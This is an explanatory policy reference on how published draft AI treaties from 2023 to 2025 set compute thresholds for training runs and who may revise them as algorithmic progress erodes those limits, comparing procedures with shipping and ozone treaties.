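# How Published Draft AI Treaties Provide for Changing Their Compute Thresholds, 2023 to 2025

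## Why a treaty that limits training computation must be able to change the limit

The most capable AI models have taken vast amounts of computation to train. Since 2023, research groups and advocacy organisations have published draft treaties under which states would limit how much anyone may use. The limit is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the treaty bans, monitors or regulates a training run. Drafters have to choose the threshold and decide who may change it later. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a threshold that was strict when the parties signed can be lax two years later.

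Private authors wrote the drafts, and no state has adopted any of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for their draft does not yet exist. The draft is in the paper's appendix and is referred to here as the November 2025 draft.

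The AI agreements that governments have reached so far do not limit training computation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, legally binds its parties to principles. Whittaker's *An international AI Treaty?* reviews duties in an earlier draft, such as transparency, accountability and privacy. None of those duties was a limit on computation, and the adopted text has no such limit either. Six countries and ten companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies it as a "diplomatic statement". It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

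Compute thresholds also appear in ordinary legislation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10^26. Both thresholds mainly trigger reporting, testing and security duties, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Several of the treaty drafts go further and ban all training above a set level.

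### What the number counts

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these parameters using data until the model performs well. A training run is one such process. The November 2025 draft defines the term broadly enough to cover pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data, and later stages such as fine-tuning, in which developers adapt the model to particular tasks.

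The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps the chips perform during the run, regardless of speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) in that week would take about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed. A developer can estimate the total before training, since it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of data items. By that rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion word fragments takes about 10^24 FLOP.

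Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they settle for computation as "an available proxy". The proxy rests on scaling laws, which are observed regularities between the computation used to train a model and how well the model predicts its data. Models that predict better tend to have wider abilities. Computation is also a practical thing to limit, because outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much a customer uses without seeing the model's design or its data, and because a developer who uses less computation on a run, with methods unchanged, gets a weaker model.

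Training computation is an imprecise measure of risk because it tracks prediction error, which tracks ability, which tracks risk, and each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises regulators not to use compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a treaty ban uses them. This doesn't make the ban a mistake, since its drafters know of no better measure that works before training. But an outdated threshold does more harm in a ban than in a reporting rule, where it leads only to missing or unnecessary reports. In a ban, it allows a dangerous model or prohibits harmless work.

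Drafters must also decide what computation to count, and they disagree. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure again each time. The AI Act's recitals instead count all computation used to improve the model before release. On estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Letting a finished model use more computation when it runs, known as inference computation, can also make it more capable, but no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to this, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A body that can change the counting rule can tighten or loosen the limit without changing the number, so "revision" has to mean any change to a threshold's value or to how it is measured.

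### How a fixed number drifts

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model of given ability be trained with less computation. Suppose methods improve by a factor g each year. After t years, a run of size C does what a run of size

C × g^t

would have done at the start. To hold ability constant, the treaty's parties would have to cut the cap from C to C / g^t.

Scher and colleagues put g at 3 and the cap at 10^24 FLOP. After one year, a training run at the cap could produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. That is the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, so a cap that excluded such models at signing would allow equally capable ones a year later. After two years, the cap would allow what once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and holding capability constant would require lowering it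 to about 1.1 × 10^23. After a little over four years, it would have to be 10^22 FLOP, the level below which their draft currently requires no reporting.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on standard text datasets, and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year of publication. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. After two years, a 10^24 cap would allow performance that once took 3.3 × 10^24 at the slow rate, or 2.8 × 10^25 at the fast rate. To offset this progress, the cap would have to fall to 3 × 10^23 at the slow rate or a little under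 4 × 10^22 at the fast rate, and the parties couldn't tell from this measurement alone which is right. The measurement also covers only pre-training, and the estimates that Barnett (2026) collects in *The Closing Window* reach as high as 60-fold a year.

Progress is also uneven from year to year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to close to two years of average progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and extrapolated the results to larger sizes. Most of the innovations gave small gains. Two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, made up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale),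 and both gave larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

If they are right, g depends on the size of the run, and progress at small scales has been much slower than the average suggests. The treaty itself may also affect g, since some of the measured progress could be a by-product of ever larger runs, which a cap would stop. Their models had under 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the conclusion relies heavily on extrapolation. Still, it is a good reason to treat C × g^t as an illustration of the problem and to be wary of writing it into a treaty as the solution.

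All this favours lowering the limit, but there are also arguments for raising it. Heim and Koessler note that regulators set thresholds low because they lack knowledge, and that they may later learn that models just above the threshold are harmless. Society may also get better at coping with models of a given ability. As computation gets cheaper and methods improve, more developers, including smaller ones, can reach any fixed threshold, which makes oversight costly. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as only an upper bound on how fast a threshold might need to fall. The cost argument seems weak for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. The argument from better knowledge is stronger, and the parties could not act on that knowledge if the treaty only allowed them to lower the limit.

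The starting values are uncertain. A table in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers eight proposals. Four concentrate on verification and leave the number open. The other four forbid training above a set level of total training computation, and the levels range from 10^24 to 10^27. At the threefold rate, that thousandfold spread equals more than six years of progress. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker thinks this sort of uncertainty counts against the whole approach. In a passage that appears in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Treaty drafters have mostly drawn a milder conclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds that they acknowledge thresholds will need periodic revision.

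### How treaties change their numbers

The slowest route is formal amendment, which changes the treaty's articles and usually requires states to consent individually. For example, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973. Each needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and according to the International Maritime Organization's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 the states instead adopted a new convention that included the changes.

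That new convention allowed a government's silence to count as acceptance of an amendment. Its technical rules are in annexes, and an amendment to most of these takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the governments, or from governments with at least half the world's merchant tonnage. IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

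A treaty can also let its parties revise an annex by an ordinary vote. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties adjust the agreed reductions without amending the treaty. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, and the decision binds every party after six months, including those who voted against it. In the original text, that majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. The London Amendment replaced this test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so neither group could outvote the other. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes both texts on its site.

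The parties can change the limit faster still by letting a technical body of expert staff propose revisions or make them itself. The AI Act has a domestic version of this, under which the European Commission may amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. States give up more control this way, and they tend to want some of it back, often through a veto that lets a single member block a decision.

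The remaining option is to write the changes into the treaty in advance. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves by rule, for instance one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. That threshold would rise as training runs grew. A treaty meant to hold ability constant needs a cap that falls, for instance by being divided by three every January. The main advantage of a schedule is that the parties don't have to agree on each change, but when they sign they must guess how fast the computation needed for a given ability will fall. If it fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, a schedule that assumed a factor of 3 would leave the cap about three times too high after two years. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic rule.

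Delay has a price that the drift formula can express. The table applies the threefold rate to the waiting times in these older treaties.

| Procedure | Wait | What a 10^24 cap admits by then |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, once the parties have decided | 6 months | what once took 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Acceptance by silence, shortest period for the 1974 shipping convention | 1 year | 3 × 10^24 |
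| Acceptance by silence, usual period | 18 to 24 months | 5.2 to 9 × 10^24 |
| Amendments to the 1960 shipping convention | 7 years without effect | 2.2 × 10^27 |

Shipping treaties have had great success with tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough parties object. If a treaty used the same procedure to change a compute cap, the new cap would be out of date by a factor of five to nine on the day it took effect, unless the parties had allowed for the change expected in the meantime. Heim and Koessler think regulators should re-examine a threshold at least every couple of months.

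### Seven questions for every draft

A rule for changing the number can fail at several points, and a draft that is careful about one of them may be silent on the next. The same questions therefore apply to each text:

- Who may propose a revision? If only governments can, technical staff who see the drift first have to find a sponsor.
- Who decides: all the parties, a small council or the technical body?
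- By what vote? Consensus gives every member a veto. A majority can bind states that disagree, which makes them less likely to join in the first place.
- How fast does a decision take effect, and can anyone act at once in an emergency?
- In which direction may the number move? Some procedures make it easier to tighten the limit than to relax it.
- On what evidence? The rule may name a test, such as measured algorithmic progress, or leave the matter to judgment.
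- What holds if nobody decides? Usually the old number stays in force. At a threefold yearly rate, the model it permits is worth about 10% more computation with each month that passes, so a state that wants a looser limit only has to prevent a decision.

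## The first draft treaties of 2023: TAISC and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) appeared in 2023. That November, Miotti and Wasil (2023) borrowed from it for their own draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (the Prohibition Treaty), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Both drafts share authors with the 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. The two drafts give exact starting limits but are much less clear about who could change them.

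### TAISC and the open letter

Scholefield and colleagues report that TAISC has two compute limits. Only an international body called the Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and even the laboratory could not develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also do safety research, including on what Bilge calls "the alignment problem", which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

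The upper limit is 250 times the lower one. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year and the lower limit did not change, then after about five years any developer could lawfully train a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit when the treaty was signed.

Both limits need a revision rule. Lowering the 10^23 limit moves work from private developers to the laboratory, while lowering the 2.5 × 10^25 limit restricts the laboratory itself. If one body ran the laboratory and set both limits, it would have a reason to lower the first and delay lowering the second. Scholefield and colleagues do not report which body would set the limits, whether they would fall on a schedule or by decision, or who could raise them. Their example of a revision procedure comes from the Prohibition Treaty.

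The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*, published shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is clearer about which way the thresholds should move. It asked governments for a treaty that combines compute thresholds with a joint safety laboratory. The signatories listed in Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. The letter's thresholds come "with a procedure to lower these over time", to keep up with better algorithms. It has no procedure for raising them. It also asks for an international commission to monitor compliance, but its list of core components doesn't specify who would run the lowering procedure. That omission is reasonable in a letter, which only has to set out aims, but a treaty would have to give someone the power to lower the thresholds.

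### What the Prohibition Treaty bans and how it counts

The Prohibition Treaty has fourteen articles, modelled partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II sets two thresholds. The Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP, and developers of systems above it must show that they follow safeguards such as information security rules and outside audits. The Moratorium Threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP, and states must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above it, whether civilian or military.

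Because the ban covers possession and use, lowering the threshold would also apply to models that already exist. Suppose a company lawfully trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the parties then cut the Moratorium Threshold to 3 × 10^23. On a plain reading, the company may no longer keep or run the model. Miotti and Wasil include no exception for models trained under an older limit. One advantage of this strict reading is that states could withdraw a model after learning that it was more dangerous than they had thought. But it would give every company with a model just under the limit a reason to lobby against the next cut. It would also be nearly unenforceable for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V3, which at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal from the treaty's first day.

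The unit of measurement is another difficulty. Article I defines FLOP as single-precision operations, meaning arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because chips process those much faster. The A100's 312 trillion operations a second are 16-bit, and the chip performs only 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. A single chip would pass the Danger Threshold in a little over five weeks at the 16-bit rate, but would need more than a year and a half at the 32-bit rate.

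The parties would therefore have to decide whether a 16-bit operation counts in full, in part or not at all. If it didn't count, most modern training would fall outside the treaty. Such a decision would be as much a revision as a new number, because it would change how the treaty measures a training run. None of the articles on revision mentions the unit. Article III provides for updates to the "definitions" of the two thresholds, and a willing conference could perhaps interpret that word broadly enough to include the unit.

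Article II would also allow later thresholds to drop computation altogether, since it requires thresholds to be based on computation only "initially." Article XI already lets individual states add rules based on other criteria, such as test results or dangerous capabilities.

### Who may change the thresholds

Four articles of the Prohibition Treaty deal with the value of the thresholds.

| Article | Who acts | What they may do | Thresholds covered |
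|---|---|---|---|
| II | The drafters | Set the starting values | Both |
| III | The parties, meeting at least yearly in Geneva | "Review" | Moratorium Threshold |
| VI | An agency that the parties have yet to negotiate | "Adjusting"; lifting on "compelling evidence" | Both for adjusting, Moratorium Threshold for lifting |
| X | The parties, at a conference held at least yearly in Geneva | "Discuss possible changes" | Both |

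The parties could presumably hold the meetings under Articles III and X as one conference, but neither article gives the conference the power to adopt a new compute threshold. There is also no voting rule, so a majority could not be sure of binding the other parties, and a state that wanted to block a change could argue that the conference is only for discussion.

Article III's narrower scope looks like an oversight, since its next sentence states that both thresholds are imperfect and "will be updated over time". The narrower scope matters because the Danger Threshold also goes out of date. The Moratorium Threshold starts a thousand times higher, a gap that progress at the threefold annual rate would close in a little over six years. By then, a developer who stayed just below an unchanged Danger Threshold could train, without any of the treaty's safeguards, a model as capable as those the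 moratorium excluded at the start. The Danger Threshold also determines which hardware states must report. Article V requires them to declare large concentrations of "advanced hardware", which Article I defines as chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold. Lowering the threshold could therefore bring more chips under the reporting duty.

Unlike many treaties with a weak review conference, the Prohibition Treaty has no amendment procedure, so the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. Under these, parties may amend a treaty by agreement, but an amendment doesn't bind a party that hasn't accepted it. This works poorly for a compute cap. If most parties accepted a cut to 3 × 10^23 and one refused, that party could go on training models up to 10^24, leaving the others at a disadvantage. The others could have adopted the lower cap without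 an amendment, because Article XI allows any group of states to set stricter rules for themselves.

The parties might argue instead that "will be updated" already authorises the conference to change the number by consensus. This reading is plausible, and probably the best one for a conference that wanted to act. But a state that disagreed could insist that the article only provides for a review. Under Article XII, the dispute would then go to negotiation or another peaceful means chosen by both sides. The old number would stay in force in the meantime.

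The revision procedure matters more as membership grows. The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it, and two governments that trust each other can agree on a new threshold informally, with or without a voting rule. Fifty members could not realistically do that, so revision would get harder as more states joined. A member that lost an argument over a revision could also leave on six months' notice, provided it declared that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

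The articles also leave the direction of change open. In the summary before the treaty text, Miotti and Wasil write that the thresholds "will need to be lowered over time", but the articles use neutral wording: the thresholds will be "updated", and the agency will be "adjusting" them. Article III gives a reason only for lowering them, namely that dangerous systems will need less computation as algorithms and other techniques, such as prompting, improve. A government that wanted a higher threshold could still point out that the articles don't forbid one and that the summary isn't part of the treaty. The neutral wording may well be better, since the parties may one day have good reason to raise a threshold, but the weakness is that raising it takes no more evidence or votes than lowering it.

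### The agency that does not exist yet

Article VI is the only part of the draft that clearly gives anyone authority over the thresholds. It makes an international agency responsible for adjusting both. But the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, and they set no deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the draft's models, has contained a similar promise about nuclear disarmament since it came into force in 1970, and all five nuclear powers it recognises still have nuclear weapons.

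Until the negotiations succeed, nobody clearly has the power to change the thresholds. The gap would do most harm in this period, because the starting numbers are fixed in the text and the capability they allow grows from the day of publication, whether or not any state has ratified. If two states ratified the draft unchanged three years after it appeared, then at the threefold annual rate its cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, slightly more than TAISC's ceiling for everyone. By the first review, one year after entry into force, the figure would be about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

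Once the agency exists, it could act faster than a conference. Miotti and Wasil do not describe who would sit on it, how it would vote or whether states could overrule it. The later agreement could settle those details, but a government deciding whether to ratify would have to accept the agency's power over the thresholds without knowing whether it would have a seat on the agency.

The agency could also end the moratorium, which "may be lifted" if the agency acquires compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains). The draft doesn't define compelling evidence or require anyone outside the agency to check it. This is odd because the agency would also research powerful AI systems, so its staff would in effect be assessing their own work. The preamble sets a different test, under which such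 systems should not be created until "the international community is confident" that they can be controlled. Article VI doesn't require the agency to meet both tests, but a later agreement could reconcile them, for example by letting the agency present its evidence and leaving the decision to the parties.

### Emergencies

If researchers published a method that cut the computation needed for a dangerous model by a factor of ten, the parties would want to lower the cap within days. No article provides for an emergency change to the thresholds. Article IV requires every state to develop and test emergency plans, but only for stopping a training run or withdrawing access to a model.

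Article II of the draft separately bans human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, regardless of how much computation they take. A government could use that ban, along with its emergency plan, to halt a run on its own territory that was well below 10^24 FLOP. The parties would also have a hotline for warning each other, and Article II obliges them to report suspected cases to the UN Security Council.

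This capability-based ban depends on each government recognising the danger and being willing to act. The compute cap exists largely because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be, so the ban is least useful before training, when it would be most needed. If one state thought a training run in another was too dangerous, the two would have to negotiate again or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision.

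### The same number two years later

Miotti and Wasil first published the treaty's companion paper of policy recommendations in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a version dated 30 September 2025, still recommends a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the figure that Scholefield and colleagues had taken from the 2023 paper. Miotti also writes that the threshold will need updating because new techniques keep making AI systems more powerful at a given level of computation.

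At a threefold yearly rate, a 10^24 cap became about seven and a half times looser in the 22 months between the treaty draft and this version of the companion paper. Keeping it as strict as it was in November 2023 would have meant lowering it to roughly 1.3 × 10^23. The cap may have stayed the same because Miotti changed little in the paper, which still treats the UK summit of November 2023 as upcoming, and because the number was only ever a starting point. The largest training runs had also grown, so the cap was further below them than before and may have looked stricter to anyone who compared it with the latest models. Still, when no rule forces a decision, even people who believe the number should fall can easily leave it in place.

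### Whether an international laboratory should be exempt

The Prohibition Treaty allows no one to train above the Moratorium Threshold, not even the agency that is supposed to study powerful systems. Two related papers differ on this point. One of them, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI and a moratorium for everyone else, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

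In the companion paper, Miotti builds on this idea with a plan that would exempt MAGIC from the moratorium and have it choose the initial threshold and update it. Signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss possible changes, much as they would under the treaty, but MAGIC would decide. The paper describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off but reverses the directions, warning that AGI could be developed outside MAGIC if the threshold is "too low", when the danger comes from one that is too high. The meaning is clear enough from context, but the same mistake in a treaty could decide a dispute.

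Hausenloy and colleagues argue for the exemption mainly on grounds of control. Models can gain abilities quickly during training, so tests on the finished product may come too late. A single facility could monitor a run throughout and abort it. They also argue that companies in a race will tend not to adopt safer designs, which may be slower and less profitable. MAGIC would have no rivals, so it could adopt them. It would first try to match existing models with designs that it could prove safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If it couldn't prove safety, it would stop and wait. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* presents the same plan as a way to take AGI development away from private firms. Hausenloy and colleagues add that sharing the scientific and economic benefits would give states a reason to join the moratorium.

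Readers noticed that the Prohibition Treaty lacked the exemption, and one argued against adding it. In this reader's view, a cap is needed because no company, army or international organisation knows how to build AGI safely. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects. If it is high enough that safety is in real doubt, MAGIC shouldn't exceed it either. The reader also thought that an absolute rule would be easier to defend in public, because people can accept a limit that applies to everyone but will be suspicious of one that a chosen group may exceed on their behalf.

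The dilemma is strong, but it assumes that a training run's risk depends only on its size. Hausenloy and colleagues would say that design and security matter too. A model that staff train on an isolated network, and can shut down at once, is less dangerous than the same model connected to the internet. This seems right for models near the cap. For much more capable systems, the argument depends on safer designs that don't exist yet, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they "currently lack substantial empirical evidence" for these designs.

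The choice also affects how the general threshold changes. An exemption for one laboratory permits a particular kind of training without changing the limit for everyone else. Without one, the only lawful way to study larger models under the Prohibition Treaty is to raise or lift the Moratorium Threshold, and lifting it requires compelling evidence of safety. Much of that evidence would probably have to come from experiments above the threshold, which the treaty forbids. Theory and work on smaller models might supply enough, but if they didn't, the agency would be under pressure, without an exemption, to loosen the limit for everyone just to allow its own research.

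However, MAGIC's work could make the threshold go out of date faster. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller opaque models, which would be easier to control. They acknowledge that if such methods were released, other developers could use them to make the largest models far more capable, so they want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. To deal with algorithmic progress in general, they propose that MAGIC lower the threshold over time. MAGIC would often be the first to know that a cut was needed, which is a good reason to let it propose or even make one.

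That reason doesn't apply to decisions about the laboratory's own work. Lowering the cap for outsiders does MAGIC no harm and protects its monopoly, but someone else would have to set and enforce a limit on MAGIC itself. *Taking control* has no such limit, apart from a general condition that MAGIC's researchers and world leaders must have compelling evidence of safety before they develop powerful systems. TAISC's ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP applies to the joint laboratory as well, which partly answers the reader's objection. But a FLOP ceiling would become less restrictive fastest for whoever had the best methods, and if the laboratory kept its discoveries secret, outsiders would struggle to tell how far the ceiling needed to come down.

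## Advocacy groups' plans of 2024: A Narrow Path and the PauseAI proposal

In October 2024, Miotti and Bilge, who had each worked on one of the 2023 drafts, published *A Narrow Path* with Dave Kasten and James Newport. It is a plan for governments to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. That same month, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) issued a new version of its proposal for a global halt to training the most powerful models. Neither is a treaty text, so a government could endorse either without binding itself to a threshold or to a way of changing it. PauseAI's proposal gives exact limits but no clause for revising them. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* has no threshold values, voting rule or revision schedule, and refers readers to the full plan.

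### A limit meant to last 20 years

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, countries immediately adopt laws and institutions to stop the development of AI that nobody can control. Phase 1 adds international institutions, so that these measures don't collapse under rivalry between states. Phase 2 builds the science of powerful AI under human control. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe the plan's regulation as a licensing regime based on compute thresholds. The regime also bans dangerous capabilities, such as AI self-improvement, and requires developers to justify the safety of their systems.

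With this order of events, national thresholds could be in force before any international body exists to coordinate changes to them. An undated brief from ControlAI, the non-profit that Miotti founded, also relies on independent national regulators to oversee companies above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". A national regulator can probably change a number faster than a conference of states. But the first country to lower its threshold would restrict only its own companies, so each regulator would have a reason to wait for the others.

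In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls the 20 years "a forcing function" because a specific number makes planners ask whether they expect their measures to hold off superintelligence for that long. On Miotti's own estimates, a compute cap that nobody revises would not. Miotti expects superintelligence in 3 to 15 years, and the upper figure covers the case where scaling slows but better algorithms and other advances continue to bring gains.

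At the threefold yearly rate, a fixed cap would become about 3.5 billion times looser over 20 years. To hold ability constant, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 2.9 × 10^14, which a single A100 chip can perform in one second. At the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' range, it would have to fall to about 8 × 10^18, or seven hours' work for the same chip. These figures aren't forecasts, since nobody expects one second of training to produce a dangerous model. They do suggest that even a perfect revision procedure wouldn't be enough to sustain a 20-year plan, because the cap might fall so low that inspectors couldn't enforce it on ordinary computers.

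The plan's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems could therefore matter a great deal for the thresholds, because it would slow the progress that makes them outdated. Readers of the summary doubted that the ban would work. One thought it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The plan's defenders replied that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. The reader answered that this still seems to include nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT.

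Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was algorithmic progress, which governments can't easily block by regulating and monitoring large data centres. This seems right for improvements that researchers can find in small experiments. It is less clear for the most important improvements, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest innovations give larger gains in large training runs. A licensing regime would at least limit who could exploit those innovations.

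### Computation, parameters and data

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues prefer computation to parameter counts because the two tend to rise together and computation is easier to monitor. Outsiders can estimate a training run's computation from the hardware and training time alone, which is one of two methods described in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. To learn the number of parameters, they would have to see the model or trust the developer.

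A limit on parameters alone would also be easy to avoid. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per word fragment, so a developer with 10^25 FLOP can train a model of one trillion parameters on about 1.7 trillion fragments, or one of 200 billion parameters on about 8.3 trillion, and the smaller model may well be better. On the podcast, Miotti cites the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which led developers to train smaller models on more data and brought large gains with no extra computation.

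Data is harder to judge. Heim and Koessler see no objective or standardised way to measure its amount and quality. As Scholefield and colleagues read them, Miotti and colleagues seem more hopeful and leave the options to future work. A revision clause that covered only the FLOP figure wouldn't let the parties add a measure of data later.

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti likewise treats compute as only the best substitute for a direct measure of intelligence, which nobody has, and concludes that AI policy shouldn't rely on compute thresholds alone.

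### Limiting a cluster's speed as well as the total

The total computation of a training run is the speed of the cluster (the linked chips that do the training) multiplied by the time it runs. A government can therefore limit the total, the speed or both. A limit on the total alone may not be enough. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 24,000 A100 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10^18 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in 16 days. Real clusters run well below full speed, but a developer could still start and finish an illegal run between two quarterly inspections.

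If the parties also limited unlicensed clusters to 3.2 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 1,000 A100s, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take a year. Inspectors could enforce the speed limit by counting chips, and they would have months to notice a long run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a related method of enforcement, in which authorised actors or automated mechanisms would control clusters above set thresholds.

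A revision rule has to cover both the limit on total training compute and the limit on cluster speed, because both go out of date. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that once took 10^25. If the parties lowered the total to match but left the speed limit unchanged, a cluster at that speed could exceed the new total in about six weeks instead of a year. To keep the year's warning, they would have to cut the permitted cluster from about 1,000 A100s to about 110.

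That cut would be much harder to agree on. A lower limit on total computation restricts future training runs, but a lower speed limit forces owners to split up, license or switch off chips they already have, including chips that only run finished models. PauseAI avoids this problem by setting no speed limit. It lists data centre inspections, energy monitoring and chip tracking as ways to verify a ban on large training runs, but whether a run is legal depends only on the model's size and expected abilities.

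### What triggers PauseAI's ban

The 9 October 2024 version of the PauseAI proposal would forbid training general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" unless their safety can be guaranteed. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or can be expected by its developers or regulators to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as software that recognises disease in medical images, are exempt.

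The parameter limit would rarely matter for a model that uses all its parameters on every word fragment. Such a model, with 10^12 parameters, passes 10^25 FLOP once it trains on more than 1.7 trillion fragments, which is under two per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model in this reference's opening example had 34 per parameter. But many developers now build models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A model with slightly over 10^12 parameters that used 30 billion for each fragment could train on 15 trillion fragments with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Its parameter count alone would make it illegal, even though it used only about a quarter of the FLOP limit. It is doubtful that such a model should be illegal, since what it can do depends on more than the number of parameters it stores.

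PauseAI also wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would approve new training runs above a certain size, for example one billion parameters. It would also approve deployments and hold periodic meetings on the progress of safety research. The proposal doesn't give the agency or the member states the power to change any of the limits. PauseAI does expect the list of dangerous capabilities to change as AI improves, but this list governs which finished models a developer may deploy and doesn't affect the training thresholds.

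### What happens as the named model ages

The reference to GPT-4 partly makes up for the missing revision clause. If a new method lets developers match GPT-4 with a tenth of the computation, any larger run using that method becomes illegal, with no vote needed, because developers can expect the result to exceed GPT-4. The ability test therefore allows less computation as algorithms improve, while the FLOP limit stays fixed. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice PauseAI's limit, so the FLOP limit was stricter at first. At the threefold rate, the ability test would have become stricter within eight months of GPT-4's training.

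| Years after GPT-4's training | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^24 | Ability |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Ability |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | Ability |

By the time PauseAI published this version, about two years after the training, most cases probably depended on the ability test, which is also the hardest to apply. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI itself admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that this threshold may be hard to enforce. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments could define compute thresholds without technological hurdles, but that capability thresholds still need significant work.

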